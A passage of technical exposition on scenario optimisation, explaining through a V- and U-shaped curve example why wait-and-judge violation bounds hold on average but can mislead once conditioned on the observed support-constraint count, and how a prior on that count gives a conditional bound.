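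In the example, the problem is to choose two design variables that give the lowest point above a set of curves. With probability 1 − q, a scenario is a V-shaped curve with its tip at a random place on a horizontal line; otherwise, it is a lower, U-shaped curve. Two V-shaped curves cross above their tips and give two support constraints, so a single support constraint occurs only if the sample contains at most one V-shaped curve. The solution then violates practically all other V-shaped curves, so the violation probability V is at least 1 − q.

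For N = 20 and q = 0.1, the violation probability is at least 90%, while the Beta formula for one support constraint would give an average of 4.8%. The wait-and-judge bound still holds because such a sample has a probability of only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸.

Dividing β by the probability of the observed count makes that bound conditional on the count, and prior knowledge can help supply this probability. Suppose that before seeing any data, the engineer considers every distribution of the count equally plausible. For the hovering circle, the count can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so each value has an average probability of 1/4. Given the observed count, the certificate is then wrong with probability at most 4β, or 4 × 10⁻⁵ for β = 10⁻⁵. Garatti and Campi develop sharper bounds of this kind and find that these bounds depend little on the choice of prior.

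In split calibration the count is always r + 1, so observing it adds no information. But the same difficulty arises when the engineer looks at the threshold, as in the corridor example with 19 flights. If acceptable thresholds are rare, most of them may be wrong even with a PAC guarantee.
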